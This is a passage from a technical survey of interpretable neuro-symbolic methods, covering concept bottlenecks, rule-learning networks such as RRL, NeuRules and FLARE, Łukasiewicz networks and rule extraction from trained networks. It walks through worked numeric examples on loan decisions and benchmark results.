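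*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) reduces the number of names that someone has to check. It also starts from a large pool of sparse features. It then trains a black-box teacher on the task and builds up a small selection of features that can imitate the teacher. Each round finds the inputs where the selection's output differs most from the teacher's, looks for features in the parts of those inputs that only the teacher uses, and adds the one that best explains the difference. Naming comes last, when only a few dozen features remain and it is practical to test a name by editing images, for example by changing an object's colour but not its shape. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, partly because a correctly named concept can be a bad reason for the decision.

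The same procedure works for text and was applied to news articles and medical abstracts. The network splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the autoencoder scores every feature at every token. Each feature's score for the whole text is its highest score at any token. A long article about tax policy with one strong football metaphor could therefore score as high on a football concept as a match report.

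### Image filters as yes-or-no predicates

A network's existing parts can also serve as predicates without a new concept layer. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, take a trained image network, keep everything up to its last layer of filters, and replace the rest with rules. A filter is a pattern of weights that the network compares with each patch of the picture, which produces a map of how strongly each patch matches. NeSyFOLD reduces this map to one number, its norm (the square root of the sum of squared responses), and counts the filter as on if the norm exceeds

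0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation

over the training images. For a filter whose norm has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the cut is at 8.8. Like equal-width bins for a debt ratio, this cut ignores the classes. The norm also discards where and how the filter responded. In a map of 14 by 14 positions, a response of 14 at one position gives a norm of 14, and so does a response of 1 at all 196 positions. One clear bathtub and a faint resemblance everywhere can therefore switch on the same predicate.

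A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M then receives a table with one row per image and one on-or-off column per filter. It first looks for conditions that hold for many images of a class and few others. If the rule still covers some wrong images, it treats those as the new target and learns a rule for the exception, in the way that "birds fly" has the exception "unless they are penguins". A typical result is

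```
IF filter 54 is on AND filter 3 is off
   AND NOT exception 1                   THEN class 2
```

which, after naming, becomes

```
IF bathtub AND NOT bed AND NOT exception 1   THEN bathroom
```

A separate rule elsewhere in the program defines exception 1, so a reader has to look up that rule to fully understand the bathroom rule.

The names come from a set of images in which people have outlined and labelled every object. For each filter, the program takes the ten images with the strongest response and scores the objects that fill the region where the filter responds. The label includes every object whose score is within a chosen margin of the highest. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives "cabinets1 door1", where the numbers distinguish this filter from others with the same name.

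Padalkar and colleagues checked the labels by looking at whether the highlighted region of a test image showed what the label said, and they counted a single matching object as a success. Widening the margin raised the success rate because a label with more objects is more likely to match. It also makes the predicate vaguer, since a label such as "cabinets or door" describes much of most kitchens and bedrooms.

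Treating each filter as fully on or off also loses more information as the number of classes grows. The rules matched the original network's classifications on 93 percent of images when the task was to tell bathrooms from bedrooms, but on only 46 percent with ten kinds of room. Training the network so that each class relies on a few strongly responding filters cut the filters in the ten-class rules from 84 to 36, which leaves fewer names to find and check. The match with the original network rose only slightly, to 49 percent.

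### Symbols that a network invents

*Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2022) starts without concept labels or a trained network. Each training example consists of two images of handwritten digits and the sum of the digits. An image network assigns one of ten meaningless symbols to each image, and a table with a cell for each pair of symbols gives the answer. The system has to learn the symbols and the table together, using only the sums as labels.

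Every choice has a confidence, and the confidence of the answer is the smallest of these. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. The network's symbol for the first image has a confidence of 0.9, its symbol for the second has 0.6, and the table cell has 0.8, so the answer has a confidence of 0.6. Training raises this number if the answer is right and lowers it if the answer is wrong. Either way, training adjusts only the choice of symbol for the second image, because the other two confidences did not determine the minimum. To avoid settling too early, the system sometimes picks a symbol at random during training.

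The finished system got 98.8 percent of the sums right. A version with twenty symbols available, and no information about how many it needed, got 97.9 percent. But the symbols are numbered arbitrarily, so symbol 7 might stand for images of a 2. Renumbering the symbols and the table in the same way changes no answer, so training can't favour the human numbering. After training, Daniele and colleagues used labelled digits to find the numbering that best matched the human one.

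The symbols matched digits because the task required it. Two different digits give different sums when added to the same number, so the system needs to tell all ten apart. If the training labels had recorded only whether the sum was even, two symbols would have been enough, one for even digits and one for odd digits such as 3 and 5. An invented symbol marks a difference that matters for the task, and people may have no word for that difference.

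Naming is easy when the possible meanings are few and known. In *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), a network takes in noughts-and-crosses boards on which images of digits stand for X, O and blank. After training, the researchers check which kind of image each of three output units responds to, and name the unit accordingly. Invented symbols may also be less clear-cut than they look. In *pix2rule*, Cingillioglu and Russo (2021) train a network to find objects, relations and rules in small pictures, and it can invent up to 14 predicates. To read the rules, they remove unneeded weights and set the others to one fixed strength. After training on 1,000 images, this reduced accuracy on a mixture of yes-or-no tasks with unfamiliar shapes from 99 percent to 55 percent, little better than guessing. With 5,000 training images, accuracy fell only to 92 percent.

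### Hidden features described by rules

The features inside a network have no names, even when its inputs do, as in a table. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) trains an ordinary network on a table and uses an autoencoder to split the activity of its last hidden layer into sparse features. The autoencoder rebuilds the activity with a weighted sum, and the network scores each class with another, so the two combine into a single weighted sum of the sparse features. Each weight shows how strongly a feature counts for or against a class.

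To find out what a feature means, Elhadri and colleagues collect the training cases that activate it most strongly and have a rule learner describe them. They set the required precision to 1.0, so everyone who fits the rule should belong to the group. The rule need not cover the whole group, however, and 20 percent is enough. The following examples come from the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year:

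| Rule that describes the feature | Cases that strongly activate it | Cases the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gain above 26,532, not listed as "other relative" | 226 | 185 (82%) |
| Not married, education level below 13, capital gain at most 8,028 | 15,294 | 11,625 (76%) |
| Aged at most 20.5, works at most 24.5 hours a week | 1,758 | 754 (43%) |
| Female, aged at most 18.5, works at most 24.5 hours a week | 978 | 236 (24%) |

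Coverage for the sample rules in this dataset ranges from 24 to 82 percent. Each rule gives a sufficient condition for strong activation but doesn't specify what else activates the feature. The natural name for the last feature in the table, "teenage girls with part-time jobs", would be false of most people who strongly activate it, since 742 of those 978 people are male, older than 18 or working longer hours. If the feature counts against a high income in someone's case, the name is therefore probably false of that person.

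Different features can also get almost the same name. Three of the sample rules require a capital gain above roughly 15,000 and differ only in a minor exclusion, such as widowed people or people older than 72. These rules cover 547, 546 and 532 people, and the three groups must be largely the same. But the features respond strongly to 1,658, 1,358 and 982 people, so most of what distinguishes them is missing from their names.

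The model predicts from the activations, not from these rules. It includes weak activations and those of features for which the learner found no rule. An average decision involves about 29 active features on the Adult data and about three on a dataset of spam emails. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable but acknowledge that the rules are learned after training and are sometimes missing. A reader can follow the exact weighted sum term by term, but what the terms refer to is only partly known.

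### Logic between the concepts and the class

Most concept bottleneck models also use a weighted sum for f, which amounts to weighted rules with one condition each. De Santis and colleagues keep the sum short by penalising weights until, on average, about five concepts account for 95 percent of the total contribution to a class. But a weighted sum can't express every relation between concepts. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the arctic fox, whose fur is either white or brown depending on the conditions. Suppose a model should accept an animal with exactly one of the two colours. With weights w and b for white and brown and a constant k, accepting each colour alone requires w + k > 0 and b + k > 0, and rejecting an animal with neither requires k ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w + b + k > −k ≥ 0, so the model also accepts an animal with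 both.

LogicCBM inserts a layer of logic gates between the concepts and the weighted sum. Each gate combines two concepts, and training chooses among all 16 possible functions of two yes-or-no inputs, such as AND, OR and "exactly one". The gates work on degrees of truth so that they can be trained gradually. For example, "exactly one of a and b" becomes a + b − 2ab. If white scores 0.9 and brown 0.2, the result is 0.74, and if both score 0.9, it is 0.18. On artificial data generated from known rules, LogicCBM recovered those rules exactly. When a person corrects a concept, the model can recompute the gates that use it.

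The gates are harder to read on real photographs. Vemuri and colleagues found that pairing the concepts at random worked as well as learning the pairs, so two concepts may share a gate for no reason. One gate for the ringed kingfisher encodes the rule that a spotted wing implies black upper parts, which is also true of every bird without a spotted wing. Each gate also computes all 16 functions, multiplies each by a learned weight, and outputs the largest product. Suppose "exactly one" has a weight of 0.6 and AND has 0.4. The gate then outputs 0.6 when one concept is true and 0.4 when both are, so it behaves more like OR than like "exactly one", even though "exactly one" has the highest weight.

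The Deep Concept Reasoner builds a new rule for every input. In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) give each concept a degree of truth and an embedding, a list of numbers without individual meanings. For each class, one small network uses the embedding to determine whether the concept appears in the rule, and another determines whether it is negated. The model then evaluates the rule using only the degrees of truth. In their example, an object is soft, yellow and not round. The networks leave out softness as irrelevant to bananas and produce the rule "yellow AND NOT round", which is true of the object. If yellow were instead true to degree 0.9 and round to degree 0.2, the rule would take the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, and the object would be a banana to degree 0.8.

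Anyone can check that the rule gives this result, but it is much less clear why the model chose this rule. The choice depends on embeddings, which can carry information that the concept's name does not cover, so the next yellow object might get a different rule. To describe a whole class, Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules from the training inputs, make them crisp and join them with OR. For the "exactly one" problem, this gives the correct formula, "a AND NOT b, OR b AND NOT a". But the model does not use the joined formula to make decisions. A new object can satisfy the formula through a rule generated for an earlier object, yet fail the rule generated for the new object itself.

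## Networks trained to be rules

The joined formulas of the Deep Concept Reasoner describe past decisions and can conflict with the next one. A network avoids this problem if each of its units computes an AND or an OR, because its trained weights are then the rules. Such a network is hard to train because training relies on gradual changes, and a predicate either belongs to a rule or doesn't. A hard cut causes the same difficulty.

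### AND and OR as arithmetic

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification*, introduced RRL, the network that draws its threshold bounds at random. Each of its rules has a weight w between 0 and 1 for every predicate, which sets how far the predicate belongs to the rule. If h is the predicate's truth and Π means "multiply over all predicates", then

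AND = Π_j (1 − w_j(1 − h_j))

OR = 1 − Π_j (1 − w_j h_j)

A predicate with a weight of 0 contributes a factor of 1 and has no effect. In an AND, a predicate with a weight of 1 contributes its truth value, so the whole product is 0 if that predicate is false. The lender's rule "steady job AND low debt" has weights of 1, 1 and 0 for job, debt and payments. During training, the weights lie between 0 and 1. With weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, an applicant who has a steady job and low debt but a late payment satisfies the rule to degree 1 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. At the end of training, weights above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0, which turns the rule into an ordinary logical rule. A last layer gives each rule points for each class.

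RRL puts AND units and OR units side by side in every layer, so a second layer can join ANDs with OR or join ORs with AND. The lender's policy is equally short in both forms, since "at least two of three" is also "(job OR debt) AND (job OR payments) AND (debt OR payments)". But a policy with ten requirements, each met by either of two documents, is much shorter as an AND of ORs. That form mentions 20 predicates, while an OR of ANDs needs 1,024 ANDs of ten predicates each, one for every way of choosing the documents.

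### Why training stalls

Training adjusts a weight according to the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. For an AND, the effect of weight w_j on the output is

−(1 − h_j) × Π_{k≠j} (1 − w_k(1 − h_k))

so it contains the terms of all the other predicates. Early in training most weights are middling and most terms are below 1. If twenty other predicates are each half true and have a weight of 0.5, every term is 0.75, and twenty of them multiply to about 0.003. A hundred multiply to about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The weight then hardly moves, however wrong the rule is.

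RRL's first remedy is to replace the product v with 1/(1 − ln v). This still equals 1 when v is 1 and falls towards 0 as v does, but far more slowly. For a hundred terms of 0.75, the output becomes 0.034, and the effect of one weight rises from about 2 × 10⁻¹³ to 0.0008.

The new function worked on a dataset of smartphone sensor readings with 561 features, where plain products failed. Plain products did work on Facebook page data with 4,714 features, because a typical page has fewer than 30 of them. An absent feature leaves its term in an OR at exactly 1, so it doesn't change the product.

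### Training the crisp rules directly

Even with healthy gradients, a network with soft weights may decide differently once its weights are rounded. Training the rounded network itself would be safer, but rounding is a hard cut, so a small change in a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value.

The straight-through estimator is a simple way around this. The network makes its decisions with rounded weights, but training computes the gradient as if rounding had a slope of 1. This works for some networks but not for RRL. Suppose a rule has soft weights of 0.60 for a steady job, 0.55 for low debt and 0.45 for no late payments, which round to "steady job AND low debt". A borrower who meets neither condition but has no late payments repaid the loan, so the rule should have been true. Training would have to remove both conditions to make it true. Removing only one leaves it false, so both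 weights have a gradient of 0 and training on this borrower doesn't change the rule.

Gradient grafting, which Wang and colleagues devised for RRL, runs two versions of the network on each case. The rounded version makes the decision and supplies the error. A soft copy, with the unrounded weights, supplies the effect of each weight:

new weight = old weight − step × (change in error per change in rounded output) × (change in soft output per change in weight)

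For the borrower above, the rounded rule gives 0 when the correct answer is 1, so with half the squared error as the loss, the first factor is −1. In the soft copy, with plain products, the effect of the job weight is −0.45 and that of the debt weight is −0.40. With a step of 0.1, the weights fall to 0.555 and 0.510. A second borrower of the same kind lowers them to 0.506 and 0.466. The debt weight now rounds to 0, so low debt drops out of the rule.

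The two factors come from different networks, so their product is not the true gradient of either one, and a step may not reduce the error. Still, on the three datasets for which Wang and colleagues plotted the training error, it fell faster and more steadily with this method than with the straight-through estimator and two other methods.

*Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) also uses the straight-through estimator but changes the arithmetic. It codes true as +1 and false as −1, and computes AND as the minimum of the inputs and OR as the maximum. Inputs that tie for the minimum share the gradient equally, so two false conditions in an AND rule each receive half. If AND were instead a product with false coded as 0, neither would receive any gradient.

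### From smooth to crisp

NeuRules trains soft rules throughout and makes them gradually crisper, a procedure called annealing. Its AND is a weighted harmonic mean instead of a product, so twenty predicates that are each true to degree 0.75 give 0.75 and not 0.003. A single false predicate still brings the mean to 0, as an AND requires, and this again removes the gradient. Xu and colleagues therefore add a small slack η:

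AND = Σ_j w_j / Σ_j (w_j (1 + η)/(h_j + η))

With the slack, a false predicate leaves a small positive value and a usable gradient. When training adjusts a rule to apply to a case, it lowers the weights of predicates that are false for that case and raises the weights of those that are true, which also tends to shorten the rule. Without the slack, F1 fell on every dataset, by 0.35 on average.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five published learners with one another's methods on 42 public datasets. The learners were RRL, NeuRules, RL-Net (a rule list in a fixed order), DR-Net (a rule set) and GradTree (a decision tree). The scores are macro-F1, a version of F1 that counts every class equally, on a scale from 0 to 100.

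| Learner | Original method | Straight-through | Grafting | Soft, crisp only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | Grafting | 31.10 | 66.84 | 58.80 |
| RL-Net | Straight-through | 63.65 | 58.54 | 55.11 |
| DR-Net | Straight-through | 57.98 | 63.21 | 41.26 |
| GradTree | Straight-through | 60.71 | 59.59 | 57.07 |
| NeuRules | Soft | 59.55 | 62.90 | 63.96 |

Only DR-Net clearly gains from a change of training method. The other networks were designed around their current methods and can fail badly with an unsuitable one. RRL mostly predicted a single class when trained with the straight-through estimator. Soft training seems risky for networks without NeuRules' gradual schedule, because the rules evaluated during training then differ from the ones put into use. FLARE also lost about eight points with soft training.

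### Learning the order of a rule list

A rule list needs an order as well as rules, and the number of possible orders grows explosively. NeuRules avoids searching through them by giving each rule a priority, a positive number that training can adjust. Among the rules that apply to a case, the one with the highest priority decides. During training, every rule has a share in the decision:

share of rule i = e^(h_i p_i / t) / Σ_k e^(h_k p_k / t)

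where h is the rule's truth, p its priority and t a temperature. Take the lender's rule list with priorities 4 to 1, and an applicant with no steady job, high debt and a clean record:

| Rule | Truth | Priority | Share at t = 1 | Share at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job AND low debt: approve | 0 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.00000 |
| No steady job AND high debt: refuse | 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.99995 |
| No late payments: approve | 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.00005 |
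| Default: refuse | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.00000 |

At the higher temperature, the rule on late payments has about a quarter of the weight in the decision. If applicants like this one usually repay, training raises its priority and lowers that of the rule above it. Once its priority is the higher of the two, the rules swap places and the list approves such applicants. At the lower temperature, the second rule determines the decision almost alone, as in a strict list. NeuRules also adds random noise to the scores during training, so that lower rules sometimes take precedence and the order doesn't settle too early. A further penalty discourages rules that decide very few or very many cases. The designer still has to choose the number of rules in advance.

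When Xu and colleagues fixed the priorities instead of learning them, F1 fell by 0.05 on average, and it fell most on two datasets with more than 30,000 cases each. Learning the priorities may not help in general, however. In the comparison by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, with all methods tuned, NeuRules scored 65.83 and RL-Net, which has a fixed order and fixed bins, scored 65.89.

### Adding up points

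If rules add points instead, they need no order, but the points can be hard to interpret one at a time. Wei and Zhu illustrate their network with a loan applicant who meets a rule stating grounds for approval and fails a rule stating grounds for rejection. Because false counts as −1, the failed rule subtracts 0.3 points from approval and 0.8 from rejection. The first subtraction alone looks like a penalty for having no grounds for rejection, but only the difference between the classes matters, so the failed rule favours approval by 0.5.

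FLARE multiplies each rule's points by its truth, so a false rule adds nothing. The truth of a rule with several conditions is the product of their truths. Take again the applicant with a steady job, a debt ratio of 0.41 and a payment a few days late, who narrowly got the loan under soft weighted rules. Suppose that a positive total means approval and that the model now has an extra rule with two conditions:

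| Rule | Points | Truth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | −3.00 |
| Steady job | +2 | 1 | +2.00 |
| Debt is at most medium | +2 | 0.4 | +0.80 |
| No late payments | +2 | 0.2 | +0.40 |
| Debt is high AND late payment | −1 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | −0.48 |
| Total | | | −0.28 |

The extra rule changes the decision from an approval, with a total of 0.20, to a refusal. Debt now affects the score through two rules, so the "+2" beside the debt rule is not the full effect of debt. If the truth value of "at most medium" rose by 0.1, this applicant would gain 0.20 points from one rule and 0.08 from the other, while an applicant with a clean record would gain 0.20 in total.

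FLARE keeps a weight for every feature and every label, chooses its conditions by using the highest, and trains these choices by gradient grafting. Products still cause a problem, because a condition gets a gradient from a case only to the extent that the rule's other conditions are true of that case. A rule with at least two false conditions on every training case therefore gets no gradient, so FLARE replaces such rules with random ones and tries again. In its standard form, FLARE trains eight models, each with 100 one-condition rules and 20 rules of up to three conditions. Because the score is a sum, averaging the eight models gives a model of the same kind, with about 270 different rules.

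Each rule can give points for or against every class. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez allowed each rule to support only one class, as in a traditional if-then rule, the score fell by 5 to 28 points on the datasets they tried with more than two classes and hardly changed on the one with two classes.

### How much the weights contribute

A rule learner may perform well because it found good rules or because it weighted ordinary ones well. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez separated these two effects in a component study published in November 2026. They ran four published learners on the 42 datasets, with five train-test splits and three random seeds. They then replaced each learner's way of combining its rules with new points for those rules, fitted by logistic regression, a standard method that finds the weighted sum that best predicts a class. Finally, they replaced the rules with random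 ones of the same size and fitted points to those.

| Learner | As published | Own rules, new points | Random rules, new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 67.00 | 71.34 | 66.26 |
| RL-Net | 63.53 | 66.64 | 52.49 |
| DR-Net | 57.89 | 59.49 | 51.16 |
| GradTree | 60.76 | 61.51 | 51.82 |
| 30 random trees | | | 72.24 |

Refitting improved RRL by more than four points without changing a single rule, and it helped on 38 of the 42 datasets. The gain for DR-Net was too inconsistent to be significant. RRL already has adjustable points, but training them together with the rules apparently doesn't get them right.

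The random rules in the last row outperformed both the published learners and the learners with new points. They come from thirty trees with random questions, each five levels deep, which together have up to 960 leaves, each serving as a rule. FLARE also scored 71.26 with 100 random one-condition rules and learned points, compared with 69.99 for RRL after tuning. The advantage over the published learners comes from having many random rules with well-fitted points. When the number and length of the rules matched RRL's own, random rules scored slightly below RRL as published, and every learner's own rules beat their random counterparts by between 5 and 14 points.

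A large supply of rules is easy to get when there are few conditions to choose from. A table with 14 numeric features and seven labels per feature has 98 possible one-condition rules, and 100 random draws would cover about 64 percent of them. Listing every one-condition rule scored 74.21, a little better than searching for 100 good ones (73.62). Search is essential when there are thousands of features. On Cora, a collection of scientific papers that FLARE classifies by the words in them and in related papers, search raised accuracy from around 50 percent to more than 70. Random combinations of rare words almost never occur together, so without search FLARE had few usable rules to weight.

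### Whether a learned condition is a discovery

People often read a learned rule as a finding about the world. Wang and colleagues do this with a model that predicts which bank customers will take out a deposit after a sales call. They conclude that middle-aged married people with low balances are more likely to take one out, and suggest that the bank adjust its strategy. The rule with the highest weight requires a balance between −122.5 and 2,606.1, a married customer, fewer than five calls in this campaign, success in the previous campaign and at least one earlier contact.

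The last condition excludes nobody, because a customer with whom the previous campaign succeeded must have had an earlier contact. Training selected the balance limits from a random set. Two of the other four rules shown allow balances up to 7,016.7, which is not obviously low, and the top rule doesn't mention age. The conditions may still reflect real patterns, but the component study shows that a model can predict well with conditions that nobody selected for a reason. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that any one condition reflects a real pattern.

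Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested this more directly on four artificial tasks in which each class was a known AND of some of ten concepts. FLARE scored a perfect 100 with or without a search for conditions. Its rules included 90 percent of the true ANDs when it searched, but only 42 percent when the conditions were random. Adding points for separate conditions can give the same result as an AND. For example, if a steady job and low debt each add one point to a starting score of −1.5, the total is positive exactly when both are true, although no rule joins them. Test accuracy therefore can't show whether the data came from a combined rule or from separate points.

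Few people would regard some of the conditions in the income model that FLARE learned from census data as real findings. One rule subtracts 0.72 points from "income at most $50,000" for people with low education, fairly high capital gains and Scotland as their native country, which can describe very few people. Another adds 0.58 points if a person's survey weight, the number of people that the record stands for, is very low. A condition deserves more trust if it reappears when one retrains the model on different samples, and if removing it and refitting the points makes predictions worse. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did not measure whether FLARE's rules are stable in this way.

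### Formulas that are exactly the weights

Łukasiewicz networks go further than weighted rules and have no separate points. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, September 2026), every unit adds its weighted inputs and a bias, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. This matches Jan Łukasiewicz's logic of degrees of truth, in which "x AND y" is max(0, x + y − 1), "x OR y" is min(1, x + y) and "NOT x" is 1 − x. The logic is strict, since joining two values of 0.5 with AND gives 0.

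A reader can translate a unit if and only if all its weights are −1, 0 or 1 and its bias has one of two values. If p weights equal 1 and n weights equal −1, a bias of 1 − p makes the unit an AND, and a bias of n makes it an OR, with NOT before every input whose weight is −1. For example, J + D − 1 is "steady job AND low debt". If L means a late payment, J − L is "steady job AND NOT late payment", and J − L + 1 is "steady job OR NOT late payment".

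To be read as a logical rule, a unit needs the right bias as well as whole-number weights. The unit J + D + P − 1, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, matches the lender's policy for all eight combinations of answers. But with three positive weights, an AND needs a bias of −2 and an OR needs 0, so this unit, with a bias of −1, is neither. In such cases Leandro's procedure splits the unit into smaller ones with two inputs and keeps the closest match. Here the candidates are formulas such as "(job OR debt) AND payments", and each is wrong for one of the eight combinations. An exact translation takes three AND units and an OR.

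Training also has to produce whole-number weights. Leandro compares three methods in ten runs on each of six datasets. The straight-through estimator always yields such weights because it rounds them, but the resulting units often have the wrong bias for an exact reading. A penalty that is zero only at −1, 0 and 1 also always yields whole-number weights, but on five datasets it produced networks that gave everyone the same answer. Leandro presents a heart-disease formula from the penalty method with 85 percent accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the 60.0 percent reported for each of the method's ten runs on the same data.

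The third method, a fast algorithm called Levenberg-Marquardt, reached whole numbers in all ten runs on one dataset and in none on another. It works better with shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The unit that adds them has two weights of 1, so a bias of −1 always makes it an AND and a bias of 0 always makes it an OR, though the layer that feeds it may still be unreadable.

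Leandro reports that only one formula in all these experiments exactly described every unit of its network. It comes from MONK-3, an artificial task about robots with attributes such as body shape and jacket colour, and it is "NOT (body shape OR jacket colour)", where each name stands for one particular value. That run classified 97.2 percent of the test robots correctly, while the average over ten runs was 71.4 percent. The formula is probably an exact description of the network, but it omits part of the rule that defines the class. Under the full rule, a robot belongs to the class if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. Of the 432 test robots, exactly 12 are octagonal with a green jacket and a sword, which matches the 2.8 percent that the run misclassified. Leandro treats the formula as the true rule and attributes the errors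 to deliberately mislabelled examples, but the designers of MONK-3 mislabelled only training examples.

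## Rules extracted from a trained network

The MONK-3 formula probably classifies every robot the same way its network does, even the robots that both get wrong. How closely rules match a network is a separate standard from how accurate they are. A lender that has used a network to decide loans for years may want rules that describe those decisions, including the mistaken ones.

### Fidelity and accuracy

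Fidelity counts agreements between the rules and the network, even when both are wrong. Accuracy compares either of them with the correct answer. Suppose ten past borrowers have repaid or defaulted, so the lender now knows whom it should have approved:

| Borrowers | Network | Rules | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | approve | approve | approve |
| 1 | approve | approve | refuse |
| 1 | refuse | refuse | approve |
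| 1 | refuse | approve | approve |
| 1 | refuse | approve | refuse |

The rules match the network's output for eight of the ten borrowers, so their fidelity is 80 percent. Both are wrong about two of those eight. The rules and the network are each right about seven borrowers, so each has an accuracy of 70 percent. In the fourth row, the rules are right and the network is wrong, which raises the rules' accuracy but lowers their fidelity.

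With two classes, the accuracy of the rules can differ from the network's by at most the share of cases on which the two disagree, here 20 percent. But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement. Two models with 70 percent accuracy agree on only 40 percent of cases if they are never wrong on the same case.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs it is measured on. In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) trained a small network to classify cars as acceptable or not from their price and technical features. A decision tree fitted to the network's outputs matched it on 95.1 percent of the test cars, but on only 38.5 percent of those the network misclassified. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 13 such cars. On census data the fall was smaller, from 94.9 to 85.5 percent. When a network with two classes is wrong, any tree that disagrees with it is right, so the tree classified most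 of the misclassified cars correctly. This made it a poor guide to why the network had failed on them.

### Querying the network as a closed box

El Mekkaoui and colleagues sort extraction methods by whether they use the network's internal structure. "Pedagogical" methods use only its inputs and outputs, so they work on any classifier. "Decompositional" methods use the network's weights and hidden units.

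Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, a closed-box method that grows a decision tree by querying the network. An ordinary tree learner divides the past cases into smaller and smaller groups, so it has few left for choosing the questions near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN can generate additional cases. To choose the question that follows "low debt: yes", it generates applicants with low debt, draws their other features at random according to how common each value is in the training data, and records the network's output for each applicant. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

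TREPAN expands the tree where it can gain the most fidelity, which it estimates for each node as

share of cases that reach the node × (1 − fidelity at the node)

The algorithm stops splitting a node once it is very likely that nearly all cases there get the same class. A size limit, 15 questions in the experiments, keeps the tree readable.

Each question can be an M-of-N condition, which is true when at least M of N predicates are true. TREPAN starts with the best single predicate and adds others one at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. For the lender's policy, it could move from "low debt" to "at least 2 of low debt and steady job", and then to "at least 2 of low debt, steady job and no late payments". This last question replaces all five questions in the lender's ordinary decision tree.

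Craven and Shavlik compared the extracted trees with trees that C4.5, a standard learner, built directly from the data. All figures are percentages on test cases:

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 71.0 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
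| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 89.2 |

On the promoter data, TREPAN's tree and the network differed by only 3 percentage points in accuracy but disagreed on 14.3 percent of cases, so the tree was right in about two fifths of the disagreements. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree used an average of 10 questions and C4.5's used 155, although TREPAN's questions were longer.

TREPAN draws each feature of its made-up cases separately, so it might generate a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job. The network's output for that case can shape the tree even though no real applicant resembles it.

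### Reading one unit

The decompositional route starts from the weights. Suppose a hidden unit receives the three lending predicates, with weights of 2.0 for a steady job, 2.1 for low debt and 1.9 for no late payments, and a bias of −3:

| Predicates that are true | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| None | −3.0 |
| Job only | −1.0 |
| Debt only | −0.9 |
| Payments only | −1.1 |
| Job and debt | 1.1 |
| Job and payments | 0.9 |
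| Debt and payments | 1.0 |
| All three | 3.0 |

The sum is positive exactly when at least two predicates are true, so the unit computes "at least 2 of 3". The small differences between the weights never change the result.

Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, turned this kind of reading into a procedure. The template for "at least M of N" has the same weight p for each of the N predicates, zero for all other inputs, and a bias of −(M − 0.5)p. The procedure finds the p that brings each template closest to the unit's actual weights, then keeps the closest template. For the unit above, "at least 2 of 3" fits best, at p = 2.0. Its squared distance is 0.02, about 0.1 percent of the squared size of the actual weights. That error is 6 percent for the best fit of "all 3" and 18 percent for the best fit of "at least 1".

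A unit with ten inputs could match any of 393,660 such expressions, counting those with negated predicates. Alexander and Mozer showed that 30 templates are enough if the inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1.

The nearest template can still be wrong. With weights of 4.0, 1.6 and 1.6 and a bias of −3.5, the nearest template is again "at least 2 of 3", with an error of 12 percent. But a steady job alone gives a sum of 0.5, while low debt and a clean record together give −0.3. The unit's output depends only on the job, so the template is wrong for two of the eight combinations.

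M-of-N rules matter because their equivalents in AND and OR are so long. Writing "at least 5 of 10" this way takes 252 ANDs, one for each way of choosing five predicates from ten. If exactly five predicates are true for an applicant, the AND that accepts that applicant has to require all five, because if it left one out, it would also accept someone with only four. Every choice of five therefore needs its own AND, and the full list contains 1,260 conditions, compared with ten in the M-of-N rule.

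Several hidden units together can express more than one can. In another of the MONK tasks, a robot belongs to the class if it has exactly two of six given attributes. Alexander and Mozer's extracted rules describe this as "at least 2 but not 3", with one hidden unit for each condition. On voting records, their rules were as accurate as the network, at 95.9 percent compared with 95.7. On promoters, the rules reached only 87.6 percent, compared with the network's 94.2. Alexander and Mozer report that an earlier method by Towell and Shavlik, which groups similar weights and then retrains the network, reached 93 to 96 percent on promoters. But many of that method's rules were inequalities with numerical weights such as 5.0 and 3.1, which are more precise but harder to reason about.

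Templates also rely on every hidden unit being almost fully on or off. Unit A in the lender's original network can output 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the decision depends on the value, so the predicate "A is on" is too coarse to replace the unit's output.

### Proving a rule for the whole network

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun uses validity interval analysis to prove rules about the network as a whole without naming its units. The method works by tracking the range of values each unit can take.

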